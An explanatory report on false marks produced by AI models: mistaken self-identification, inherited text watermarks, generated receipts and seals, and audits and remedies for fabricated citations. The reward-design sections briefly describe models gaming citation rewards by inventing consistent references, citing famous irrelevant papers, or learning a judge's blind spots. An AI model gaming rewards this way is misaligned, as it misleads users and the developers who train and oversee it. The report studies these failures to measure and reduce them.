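A model can't look up who made it unless its developer has put the answer in its training or instructions. Otherwise, the question is like the one about a stranger's birthday in Kalai and colleagues' argument, and the model may be most likely to name the company that most often follows "I was made by" in its training text.

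When a model wrongly identifies itself as a rival's chatbot, that is much weaker evidence of its origin than a watermark. The developer may have trained it on the rival's outputs, but the web also contains many conversations in which well-known chatbots introduce themselves. Suppose that models trained on a rival's outputs name that rival in 30% of conversations, and models trained only on ordinary web text do so in 10%. A wrong answer would then only triple the odds that the developer trained the model on the rival's outputs, which would raise a probability of 10% to 25%.

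When a model names the wrong maker, though, it makes a much clearer claim than a watermark does, because it is directly answering a sincere question. The answer is an error if the model has no better information, but it can't be excused that way if the model's instructions name the true maker. Either way, the developer knows the answer and can easily supply it, so it has little excuse for not fixing the mistake after users report it.

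### Watermarks hidden in text

Some developers add a hidden statistical watermark to a model's text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured and other words afresh at each step, and the software makes the favoured words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check for it by counting the favoured words.

If a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each step, an ordinary 200-word text should contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, and fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary texts would reach it by chance.

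The pattern can pass to another model that trains on the watermarked text, because the second model learns some of the same word preferences. Suppose that its answers contain 106 favoured words in every 200. One answer would look ordinary, at less than one standard deviation above the average. But 100 such answers would contain 10,600 favoured words where chance predicts 10,000, and the standard deviation for that much text is only about 71. The excess is now more than eight standard deviations. (These sums treat each word as an independent draw, which real text only approximates.)

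An inherited watermark is therefore much like the Getty logo, except that only people with the key can detect it. It is evidence that the second model learned from the first, directly or through text others posted online. But it doesn't establish which model wrote a particular text, so if a university's detector attributes a student's essay to the first company's model, it may be wrong, and the student may have trouble showing why.

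### Seals, receipts and identity documents

Someone who asks for a restaurant receipt for £64, dated last Tuesday, wants the false mark, unlike the person who asked for a picture of two girls hugging and didn't want a watermark.

Stability argued that users are responsible for the illegal pictures they deliberately generate, and should be responsible for watermarks too. Smith answered that a watermark can appear when the user hasn't tried to produce one, and that whether users feel responsible for a picture may depend on whether they meant to produce it.

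A receipt is useful to an employer because it is a trace of a sale, printed by the till when the sale happens. A generated receipt looks like such a trace, but the model produces it without any information about a sale. As with the forged pharmacist's letter, a user who submits it with an expenses claim deceives the employer, and the model's part is closer to helping with a fraud than to lying.

If the meal really cost £64 and the user has lost the receipt, the claim for the money is honest, but the employer still has a false belief about where the document came from. It also thinks it has independent evidence of the price when it has only the user's word.

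A film-maker may need a convincing fake document as a prop, and a bank may need one to train its staff to spot fakes. A model often can't tell these users from fraudsters. It makes sense for AI companies to be stricter about passports than about receipts, since a convincing fake passport can do far more harm and few honest users need one.

Sometimes the user is misled too. A charity might ask for an attendance certificate for its volunteers, and the model might add a government crest because many certificates have one. If nobody notices, the charity hands out a false endorsement it never asked for. This case is much more like the Getty watermark than the forged receipt, and the model's developer bears more of the responsibility.

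### What signed metadata can establish

Content Credentials are a provenance mark that doesn't depend on how a picture looks. A camera or program attaches a record to the file. The record may state what made the file and how somebody edited it. It includes a short code calculated from the file's contents, and the maker of the camera or program signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate.

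A valid signature shows that whoever controls the key signed this record for this file, and that neither the record nor the file has changed since. It doesn't show that the record is true, so the viewer still has to trust the signer. It also doesn't show that a photograph depicts what its caption describes, because a camera signs photographs of staged and real scenes alike.

A missing provenance record shows very little about a picture's origin. Most pictures have never had one, and websites often discard the metadata from uploaded files. A newspaper that rejected every photograph without one would reject many genuine photographs.

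If Stability had attached credentials to the picture of the two girls, the file could have carried a true record that an AI model had made it, even though the visible watermark named Getty. A viewer who checked the record would have known to trust it over the watermark, but most viewers would probably have looked only at the picture. An image model can also learn to draw the Content Credentials icon, like any other logo that recurs in its training data, and a viewer who didn't check for a record wouldn't know that the icon wasn't linked to a signature.

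## How can false marks and their effect on readers be measured?

Unlike signed metadata, most marks have no signature to check, so an auditor has to look for what the mark refers to, such as a paper or a licence. Researchers have mostly done this for citations.

A full citation audit has five steps:

1. Prompt a model for references, or collect references from published papers.
2. Extract each reference and split it into title, authors, year and other fields.
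3. Look it up in several indexes.
4. Separate works that don't exist from works that the auditor couldn't check.
5. Read the works that do exist and decide whether they support the claim.

### Getting the references

A fabrication rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. An auditor could ask a model whether grapefruit juice is safe, ask for a source as well, or ask for a source from the last few years, and would probably get very different numbers of fabrications. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, databases confirmed 38% of Claude Sonnet's references when the prompt asked for five. That fell to 12% when the works also had to come from a recent range of years, even though the model kept to the dates almost every time.

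Errors in extracting citations can invalidate an audit. In January 2026, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to any source. Its author, H. Kemal İlter, published a correction in November that lowered the rate to 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 he could check.

İlter's original program had read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. It joined article identifiers to the web addresses that followed them, looked up the result and found nothing. It also counted fragments of tables as references. It recovered no references from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. None of the 939 references that the program had labeled phantoms was fabricated. For the correction, İlter read the reference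 lists from the authors' source files.

### Looking them up

No single index covers every source, so Naboulsi's study of post-training used five, including PubMed for medicine and CourtListener for US court opinions. The academic indexes don't hold case law, so a court opinion missing from them may still be real. When CourtListener couldn't match a legal citation, Naboulsi therefore recorded it as unverifiable, not fabricated.

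An index search usually returns titles similar to the one in the reference, and the auditor has to decide how similar is enough. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* scores each match from 0 to 100 and counts a reference as real if it scores at least 80. By that rule, about 42% of its 69,557 references were hallucinated, ranging from 11.4% to 56.8% across the ten models. With a threshold of 65, the overall rate falls to about 17% and the range narrows to 9.3% to 23.8%. The order of the models also changes, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 dropping from sixth place to last.

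The lower threshold seems more accurate. A language model with web search checked 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79 and confirmed 71 as real. The headline rates therefore probably overstate fabrication by a lot.

A search can also fail because a server didn't respond, or because nobody has indexed a real thesis. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, between 36% and 61% of references were "unresolved", depending on the model and the prompt. A hand check of 35 of these found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, while 15 remained unresolved. An auditor who counted all unresolved references as fabricated, or all as real, would be badly wrong.

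Ready-made tools don't yet detect false citations reliably. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, at 20, but missed 15 of the problematic references.

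False alarms matter more in published papers, where fabrications are rare. If one reference in 1,000 were fabricated, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would raise more than 500 false alarms for each fabrication it caught. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and could confirm only 30 as fabricated.

### A wrong detail or a work that doesn't exist?

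Naboulsi counted a reference to a real work as real even if the year or journal was wrong, but counted a real title with a different work's authors as fabricated. The underlying test is whether the details together still identify one real work. A wrong year is only a small mistake, but if a chatbot combines one paper's title with another paper's authors, the reference describes something that nobody wrote.

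Some references are hard to place even with this rule. İlter found nine "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One has the correct identifier for the well-known paper "Self-Refine", but lists invented authors and adds words to the title. A reader who follows the identifier reaches a real paper on the right subject. An automated comparison of authors picked out only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

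Other audits are more lenient. A September 2026 test, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, counted a reference as verifiable if its title matched a real paper and its identifier led to that paper, even if the authors were wrong. The author list was right in 51.7% of these references. In the rest, the first author was usually correct and the model had invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same under this rule (78% and 77% of references were verifiable), but Opus got the authors right in 79% of its verifiable references and Sonnet in 29%.

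Large audits skip the last step, checking whether the cited work supports the claim. Naboulsi planned a separate label for real works that don't support the claim, but the AI judge in the study never used it. The 26-model test didn't include this step, because several papers may support the same claim and judging whether they do takes an expert. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, think that unsupportive citations are more common than non-existent ones and harder to detect. The rates in the rest of this section don't count unsupportive citations.

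### How wrong can the auditor be?

Naboulsi tested the audit by comparing the pipeline's verdicts on 50 citations with labels assigned by hand without knowledge of those verdicts. Database look-up alone matched the hand labels only 46% of the time, because it couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works that the databases don't cover. Adding the AI judge, which could search the web, raised agreement to 96%.

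That figure is less impressive than it looks because 44 of the 50 citations were real, so a program that called everything real would have scored 88%. Naboulsi therefore checked another 150 citations, chosen to include more fabrications. The pipeline scored 72% on these, against 55% for calling everything real. It caught 57 of the 73 fabrications, and 16 of its 73 "fabricated" verdicts were wrong. The misses and false alarms cancelled out, so its count of fabrications was right even though many of the individual labels were wrong.

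The databases also accepted some fabricated citations. Of 20 citations that they had confirmed as real, 8 were fabricated. This can happen when, for example, an identifier leads to a real work other than the one the reference describes. Naboulsi had the judge recheck 6,852 citations of this kind, and it classified 27% as fabricated. The correction raised the share of citing answers with a fabricated citation from 51% to 56%.

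The judge also became stricter during the study. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and about half of the remaining 15,480, although the mix of citations hardly changed. If Naboulsi had audited one model early in the run and another late, the second would have looked worse even if the two were equally accurate. A statistical test found no sign that the shift affected some training stages more than others. Naboulsi assigned all the hand labels, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed with them.

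### Rates and their denominators

The 26-model test used 69 passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference removed, and asked models without web search to supply it. Across 24,518 responses, the share with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, depending on the model. It was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026, compared with 55.4% overall. Newer models do better, then, but about a third of their responses still named a paper that doesn't seem to exist. (The task was a hard one. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference had itself been a fabrication, so there may have been no obvious right answer.)

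Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated references in 13.0% of all its responses. The rate across all responses is the right one for estimating how many users will receive a fake reference, and Opus 4.8 does better on it. A user who already has a reference needs the rate among references the model gave, which is lower for Sonnet 4.5.

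Audits of published papers can measure fabrication per paper or per reference. Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who also ran the 26-model test, audited open-access papers in PubMed Central. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Papers in the audit had about 39 checkable references each, and the 2026 rate amounts to roughly one fabrication per 7,000 references. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but Practical Neurology notes that the team didn't estimate how many fabrications it had missed.

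Zhao and colleagues estimated that papers in four large archives gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. They counted references whose titles matched nothing in the indexes, used the rate before ChatGPT as a baseline for ordinary errors and gaps in the indexes, and treated the excess as hallucinated. This method estimates a total without identifying which citations are hallucinated. The data ended in August 2025, so the full-year figure also depends on the assumption that the trend continued until December.

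| Audit | What it counted | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26-model test | Responses with a fabricated reference | All responses, including refusals | 10.2% to 98.4% by model |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | References without a close match | References that models gave | 11.4% to 56.8% by model |
| Topaz and colleagues | Papers with a fabricated reference | Open-access biomedical papers, early 2026 | 1 in 277 (0.36%) |
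| Zhao and colleagues | Unmatched references above the earlier baseline | References in each archive, August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% by archive |

These rates can't be ranked against each other because a paper with 40 references has 40 chances to contain a fabrication, while a response in the 26-model test had one.

Even two audits of the same archive can produce very different counts. Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated citations in August 2025 alone, while Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in just over three years. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which many invented references in published papers probably lack. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues covers references without identifiers too, but it would also be inflated by anything else that increased unmatched titles, such as authors citing more new preprints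 that no index holds yet. The true number could well be several times the count by Topaz and colleagues.

### Why published papers don't reveal the model's share

A reference in a published paper has already passed an author who could have checked it, and often reviewers as well. Roughly, the share of published references that are fabricated is

*s* × *f* × *e* + *h*

where *s* is the share of references that come from a model, *f* is the share of those that the model fabricated, *e* is the share of fabrications that escape every check, and *h* is the share of published references that are fabrications from other causes.

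Suppose that *h* is zero and 2% of fabrications escape. If authors take 20% of their references from models that fabricate 10% of the time, the published rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.04%. If they take only 4% from models that fabricate half the time, the published rate is again 0.04%. An audit of the papers alone can't distinguish these cases.

Some evidence exists for each part of the formula. People fabricated references before chatbots existed, and Topaz and colleagues found patterns that suggest paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers. In *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026) found eight fabrications among 127,063 references in papers from 2023, when few published papers can have involved a chatbot. So *h* is probably small but not zero. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated citations in fields whose abstracts showed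 more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). This suggests that models are a major cause of the rise, though it doesn't show where any particular reference came from.

Checks after submission catch few fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations get past the moderators of arXiv, a preprint archive. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to the journal versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025 after three to five reviewers had read each paper. Authors' own checks before submission probably matter most, but they leave no public record.

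*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that papers with false citations at the ACL's language technology conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.28% to 2.59%. Such a rise is not evidence that models are getting worse. The newest models in the 26-model test fabricated less than the older ones. Most likely, more authors are using models without checking the output.

### Licences, seals and watermarks

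The same steps work for licence numbers, because many licensing bodies publish registers. An auditor could ask a chatbot persona about its credentials in several ways, note the profession, place and number it gives, and search that place's register for the number. The number might not exist, or it might belong to a real doctor. If the persona never names a place, the auditor may have to record the claim as unverifiable.

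No chatbot holds a medical licence, so the auditor knows the claim is false before searching the register. The search still shows what a suspicious user would find. An invented number would have no entry, which would expose the persona as false, but a real doctor's number could make it more convincing.

Signatures have no general public register. If an auditor finds a suspicious certificate online bearing a ministry's seal, comparing it with a picture of the genuine seal shows only how closely the two seals match. To learn whether the ministry issued the certificate, the auditor has to ask the ministry. If it doesn't reply, the certificate counts as unverifiable.

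Testing a model directly is much easier, because the auditor knows where the outputs came from. If a model generates 1,000 vaccination certificates, no health ministry issued any of them, and every ministry seal on them is false. Picture agencies' watermarks on generated images are false for the same reason. Naboulsi used this approach for citations by writing questions about works that don't exist. Whether a grey smudge counts as a watermark is still a matter of judgment, so at least two people should decide separately. The prompts should come from ordinary users, because prompting with Getty's own captions produced watermarks in versions of Stable Diffusion that may rarely have generated them otherwise.

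Web addresses don't have a complete register either, but an archive can partly replace one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a test of ten systems, most of them with web search. A link counted as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, had no copy of it. Between 3% and 13% of links met this definition. For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% of links were dead, but only 3.5% were both dead and missing from the archive, so most of its dead links had once worked. Because the archive doesn't hold every page, some of the "hallucinated" links were probably real too.

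### From false marks to misled readers

Fabrication rates leave out the reader. A model that invents many clumsy references may mislead fewer people than one that invents a few convincing ones. A simple measure of the misleading effect multiplies three shares:

misleading effect = *f* × *b* × *u*

- *f* is the share of outputs that contain a false mark.
- *b* is the share of readers of those outputs who take the mark as real.
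- *u* is the share of those believers who don't discover the error.

The table applies this to two imaginary models that each answer the grapefruit question for 1,000 users. All the numbers are made up for illustration.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a fabricated citation (*f*) | 30% | 12% |
| Readers who take it as real (*b*) | 40% | 90% |
| Believers who don't find out (*u*) | 50% | 80% |
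| Misled readers per 1,000 answers | 60 | 86 |

Model B misleads more people than model A, even though A fabricates two and a half times as often. B would have to cut its fabrication rate to about 8% to mislead as few people as A.

Each step depends on an assumption. The first share counts an answer with three fake references once. It keeps refusals in the denominator because a user who gets a refusal isn't misled. It also assumes that one person reads each answer and that the audit's errors are small or cancel out.

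The second share applies to the model's real users only if the participants in the experiment resemble them. The experimenters must also ask participants whether the cited paper exists, which the existing experiments on citations and trust didn't do.

The third share needs a time limit, such as the moment when the user decides whether to drink the juice. Researchers should also measure it only among readers who believed the mark. Suppose half of a model's fake references fool every reader permanently and the other half fool no one. Then *b* is 50% and *u* is 100%, so half of the readers who see a fake reference are misled. If researchers counted readers who never believed the reference as having discovered the error, they would put *u* at 50% and conclude that only a quarter were misled.

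It isn't known whether real models would change places as A and B do, but their fabrications seem to differ in how convincing they are. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the engineer M. Z. Naser trained a classifier to recognise hallucinated references from their text alone. On models it hadn't seen in training, the classifier ranked a hallucinated reference as more suspicious than a real one 92% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, but only 67% of the time for Kimi K2.5. The two models had similar hallucination rates at the stricter matching threshold (45% and 47%). Kimi's fabricated references might well fool more people, although readers don't judge references the way a classifier does.

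The effect of a false reference also depends on how many people read it, and a journal article can have thousands of readers. Few of those readers will hear about the error from the journal. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works.

The measure also counts every misled reader equally, whether the fake reference concerned a brownie recipe or a drug dose. Developers who use it to compare models should report results for medical and legal questions separately, because many harmless cases could otherwise hide a few dangerous ones.

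## Can false marks be trained or engineered away?

Publishers rarely correct a fabricated citation once it is in print, so most remedies try to stop it earlier. Users can change the prompt, and developers can change the model's training or the system around it. Journals and courts can penalise whoever signs the document. A low count of false marks doesn't by itself show that a remedy works, because a model that never cited anything would have none.

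### Permission to say "I don't know"

The cheapest remedy is an extra sentence in the prompt. One of Naboulsi's four prompts told the model to say so plainly if it wasn't certain that a source exists, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". Only 31.9% of answers to this prompt contained a citation, compared with 67.7% when the prompt was the question alone. The share of answers with a fabricated citation also fell:

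| Type of question | Question alone | With permission to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16% | 11% |
| Obscure work | 29% | 8% |
| No such work | 55% | 14% |

Most of this gain came from the models citing less often. Averaged over the three types, fabrication fell from about 34% of answers to 11%. Citing half as often, with no change in reliability, would have lowered the rate to about 16%, which accounts for roughly four fifths of the improvement.

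The rest came from the answers that still had citations. About half of these contained a fabrication under the plain prompt, compared with about 35% when the models had permission to abstain. Fabrication fell much more for obscure and imaginary works than for well-known ones, so the models probably abstained more often when they had nothing real to cite, and didn't necessarily recall references any better.

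The models also left out some good references. The share of answers with citations and no detected fabrication fell from about 34% to 21%. These are averages over twelve checkpoints, and Naboulsi found that permission helped some of them far more than others.

None of the prompts both asked for sources and allowed the model to say it had none. That combination would be the most useful to test, because the grapefruit user wants a source.

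### Letting software copy the record

A model with web search can look up a reference but may still copy it incorrectly. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the titles and authors of 931 real papers. They asked for each reference in BibTeX, a standard format with separate fields for details such as the year and journal.

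The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Most errors were omissions or partial matches, and only 1.8% of fields were invented. For papers from 2025 and 2026, the models got only 65% of fields right, although they searched for nearly all of those papers. Evidently, a model can find a page and still copy it incorrectly.

Rao and Callison-Burch then had software fetch each paper's record from bibliographic databases, and asked the model to correct its first attempt against that record. This raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, call the database and write the reference in one process, that error rate was 4.8%.

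The test probably makes the two-step method look better than it is. The software looked papers up by the web address or identifier in the benchmark's own data, while the model in the one-step version had to find these itself. The same software had also supplied much of the answer key.

A stricter design never lets the model write the reference. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, the model searches DBLP, a computer science database, and picks a paper. It passes the paper's database key to a program, which fetches the record and writes it straight to a file. The model chooses the reference's label in the user's document, but it can't alter the author, title or page numbers.

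The experiment used 104 deliberately vague requests, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and ran each design three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Result | Web search only | Database search, model writes the record | Database search, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
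| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names, changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad, for example. Having software copy the record from a database prevents this, but if the model picks the wrong paper, the software will copy that paper's record just as accurately. The method also works only for papers in the database. Every paper in the test came from DBLP, a computer science bibliography that would be little use for questions in other fields, such as one about grapefruit juice.

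Some academic search tools apply the same idea to whole answers. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a typical version. The system tags each paper it retrieves, for example as R1, and the model puts these tags in its answer. A script then checks that every tag belongs to a retrieved paper. If one doesn't, the model has to try again. If they all do, the script adds the full references. Tay checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found some wrong details but no invented papers. This was a small, informal test, but one would expect that result from the design.

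### Real sources that don't support the answer

The script can confirm that the system retrieved R1, but not that R1 supports the sentence. The model may have taken the claim from R2 or overstated what R1 found.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases before answering. At the time, some providers were advertising "hallucination-free" citations. The tools hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. These hallucinations included wrong or unsupported statements of law as well as invented cases. The preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), reports that the best tool, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of questions accurately.

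Those figures are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study didn't cover the companies' 2025 products, CoCounsel and Protégé. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three newer legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US research questions. The four AI tools scored within four points of one another and did at least as well as the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But a high accuracy score doesn't mean that every source supports the sentence it is cited for.

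In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) looked at support more directly. They split the answers of eight research systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) into separate claims and counted the answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The best system, which used GPT-5, had such a claim in 20% of answers about EU data protection law and 8% of answers about a national civil code. The worst, which used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, reached 48%.

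The search method mattered too. GPT-5 went from 20% to 36% on data protection when a different method supplied its passages. Some questions also contained a false premise, such as that the law requires companies to file their assessments in a public registry, and many systems answered as if it were true.

The exact rates are doubtful. Das and colleagues also count answers with a *contradicted* claim. By their definitions, this stricter count can't exceed the broader one, yet for the best system on the civil code the stricter rate is 17% and the broader rate is 8%. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, that system's broader rate on the civil code was 34%. The study is still good evidence that retrieval leaves many unsupported claims, but it isn't good evidence of how many a lawyer using a commercial product would see.

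### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also try to train the habit out of the model. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two ways of scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Both give −1 for a wrong answer, but the first also gives −1 for "I don't know", while the second gives it 0.

The difference matters because the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives five wrong answers and abstains three times. Under the first scheme, all eight attempts score −1, so training reinforces none of them. Under the second, abstentions score 0 and the average is −0.625, so training makes abstention more likely and the wrong answers less likely. The second scheme scores answers like the exam with a one-point penalty in Kalai and colleagues' argument, but uses the scores for training instead of testing.

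As a side effect, a model can learn to abstain too much. Early in training it gets few hard questions right, so many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining scores highest in those groups. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and finds that it can keep accuracy from improving or even lower it. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the scores are equal and it stops learning from that question.

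Several 2026 experiments tested ways to manage this trade-off. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can directly control how much accuracy they give up for fewer hallucinations by changing the size of the reward for abstaining. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the reward during training based on the results of the model's attempts at each question. Their method kept the original model's accuracy but beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

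These experiments train general honesty about the limits of a model's knowledge, and they score only the answers, not the references. In the grapefruit case, a model may be able to warn correctly that the juice is risky with a certain medicine, yet be unable to name a paper that supports the warning. It would have to answer the question and abstain only on the source. A reward that grades the whole response as right, wrong or abstaining doesn't train a model to do that.

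### Rewarding sources

Rewards for citations can easily encourage consistency without ensuring that the sources are real. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them. One part of its reward gives 1 point if the citations in the text exactly match the reference list, and −1 if they don't. A model could earn that point with a list of invented papers, as long as it cited all of them.

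Checking that each paper exists would fix that problem but create another. If a developer adds a point for every reference found in a database and deducts one for every reference that isn't, the safest strategy for a model is to cite famous papers, relevant or not, because it can reproduce them almost word for word. The grapefruit user might then get a perfect reference to a famous trial of a blood-pressure drug. An audit of fabricated citations would show a great improvement, but the user would find this source harder to recognise as worthless than a fabricated one.

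In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward penalized false citations before using it to train a model. They took logged answers from models that search for evidence, replaced a citation in each with one to a real passage the model had never retrieved, and scored the answers again. The reward already rejected sources that didn't exist, but in 4.3% of cases the altered answer scored at least as well as the original. This rose to 6.7% when they picked the highest-scoring of up to eight replacements. After they increased the penalty for citing unretrieved passages, no altered answer scored as well as the original on any of 593 questions.

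Training with the larger penalty reduced unsupported citations by only 1.7 percentage points, and Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out an accuracy loss of more than two points on one of three question sets. The penalty applied in just 18 of 58,368 training attempts, so the model had few chances to learn from it. They also note that even a perfect check that the model retrieved a passage wouldn't establish that the passage supports the claim.

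A reward for support has to depend on a comparison between the claim and the text of the source. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, uses a second model to make this comparison. Each cited claim gets 1 point if its sources fully support it, half a point if they partly support it and zero if they don't support it. A claim without a citation gets the point only if it didn't need one, so the model can't avoid the test by citing nothing. The citation to the blood-pressure trial would pass this reward's separate check that the source exists, but score zero for support.

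The judge reads stored extracts, so it may miss a caveat elsewhere in the paper. It can also be too lenient, and a model in training will tend to learn to make whatever errors the judge accepts. Developers would therefore need people who know the subject to check a sample of the judge's decisions throughout training.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) does not need a judge. It trains a small model on passages whose original citation is known, and rewards the model only for choosing that citation. The reward takes little compute to calculate and is hard to game, but the model gets nothing for choosing a different paper that supports the claim equally well, and the method assumes that the passage's author cited a suitable one.

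### Cleaning the training data

A developer can remove watermarked images from the training data so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce the mark. Stability did this for Stable Diffusion XL, which then rarely produced watermarks, even when Getty's team tried to get them. This is strong evidence that filtering helps, although XL differed from earlier versions in other ways.

A filter that caught 99% of a million watermarked photographs would leave 10,000 in the training data, and nobody has established how few examples a model needs to learn a mark. A strict filter also discards unmarked pictures that have lettering on them.

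Filtering has a less obvious drawback for photographers. If the developer removes the marked copies and keeps unmarked copies of the same photographs, the output no longer misleads viewers, but the agency loses its most visible evidence that the developer used its pictures.

Developers can't remove citations in the same way, because users want models to cite sources. But they could check the references in the example answers they use for supervised fine-tuning, the stage where most of the rise in Naboulsi's study occurred. Removing false references might not be enough, since examples that cite real papers the model can't recall could have the same effect.

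### Holding the signer responsible

Journals and courts can't retrain a model, so they hold its users responsible. In 2026 the preprint archive arXiv made clear that it may ban authors for a year on "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI-generated content. According to Tay, such evidence could be an invented reference, a stray remark from the chatbot, or dummy figures that the authors forgot to fill in. Once the year is over, arXiv will take a paper from them only if a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy on X and explained it to *Nature*.

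The policy doesn't forbid using AI, but it holds authors responsible for checking their references, so arXiv doesn't have to work out whether a model or an author invented one. The policy's effect will depend on how often arXiv detects non-existent citations, and Zhao and colleagues estimated that most get past its moderators.

Publishers can also retract work after publication. Tay gives the example of a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it couldn't verify 25 of the 46 references. Retraction warns later readers, but other authors may already have relied on the work.

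Courts take a similar view of lawyers. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a US case in which a party defended using Lexis+ AI by pointing to its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court still fined the attorney $3,500 and ordered him to inform the Bar. LexisNexis later promised only to reduce hallucinations. Newer tools haven't ended the problem. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel.

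Lawyers are held responsible because of what their signature means. In US federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs and files a document certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The judge relies on that certification, much as a patient relies on a licence number. A lawyer who signs without looking up the cases therefore gives a false assurance, even if they believed every case was real.

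Lawyers are the most practical people to hold responsible for checking their citations, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to do it. A lawyer can look up 20 cases before filing, but if nobody does, the opposing side and the court each have to look them up later.

Lawyers' duty to check citations doesn't excuse the vendor. A company that advertises reliable citations encourages its customers to skip those checks, and it knows far more than they do about how often its product fails. Courts can hold lawyers to their duty while regulators or customers pursue the company for its advertising.

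The grapefruit user has no such protection. Nobody signs the chatbot's answer before he reads it, and he may not know how to check a medical reference, so for people like him the checking has to happen inside the product.
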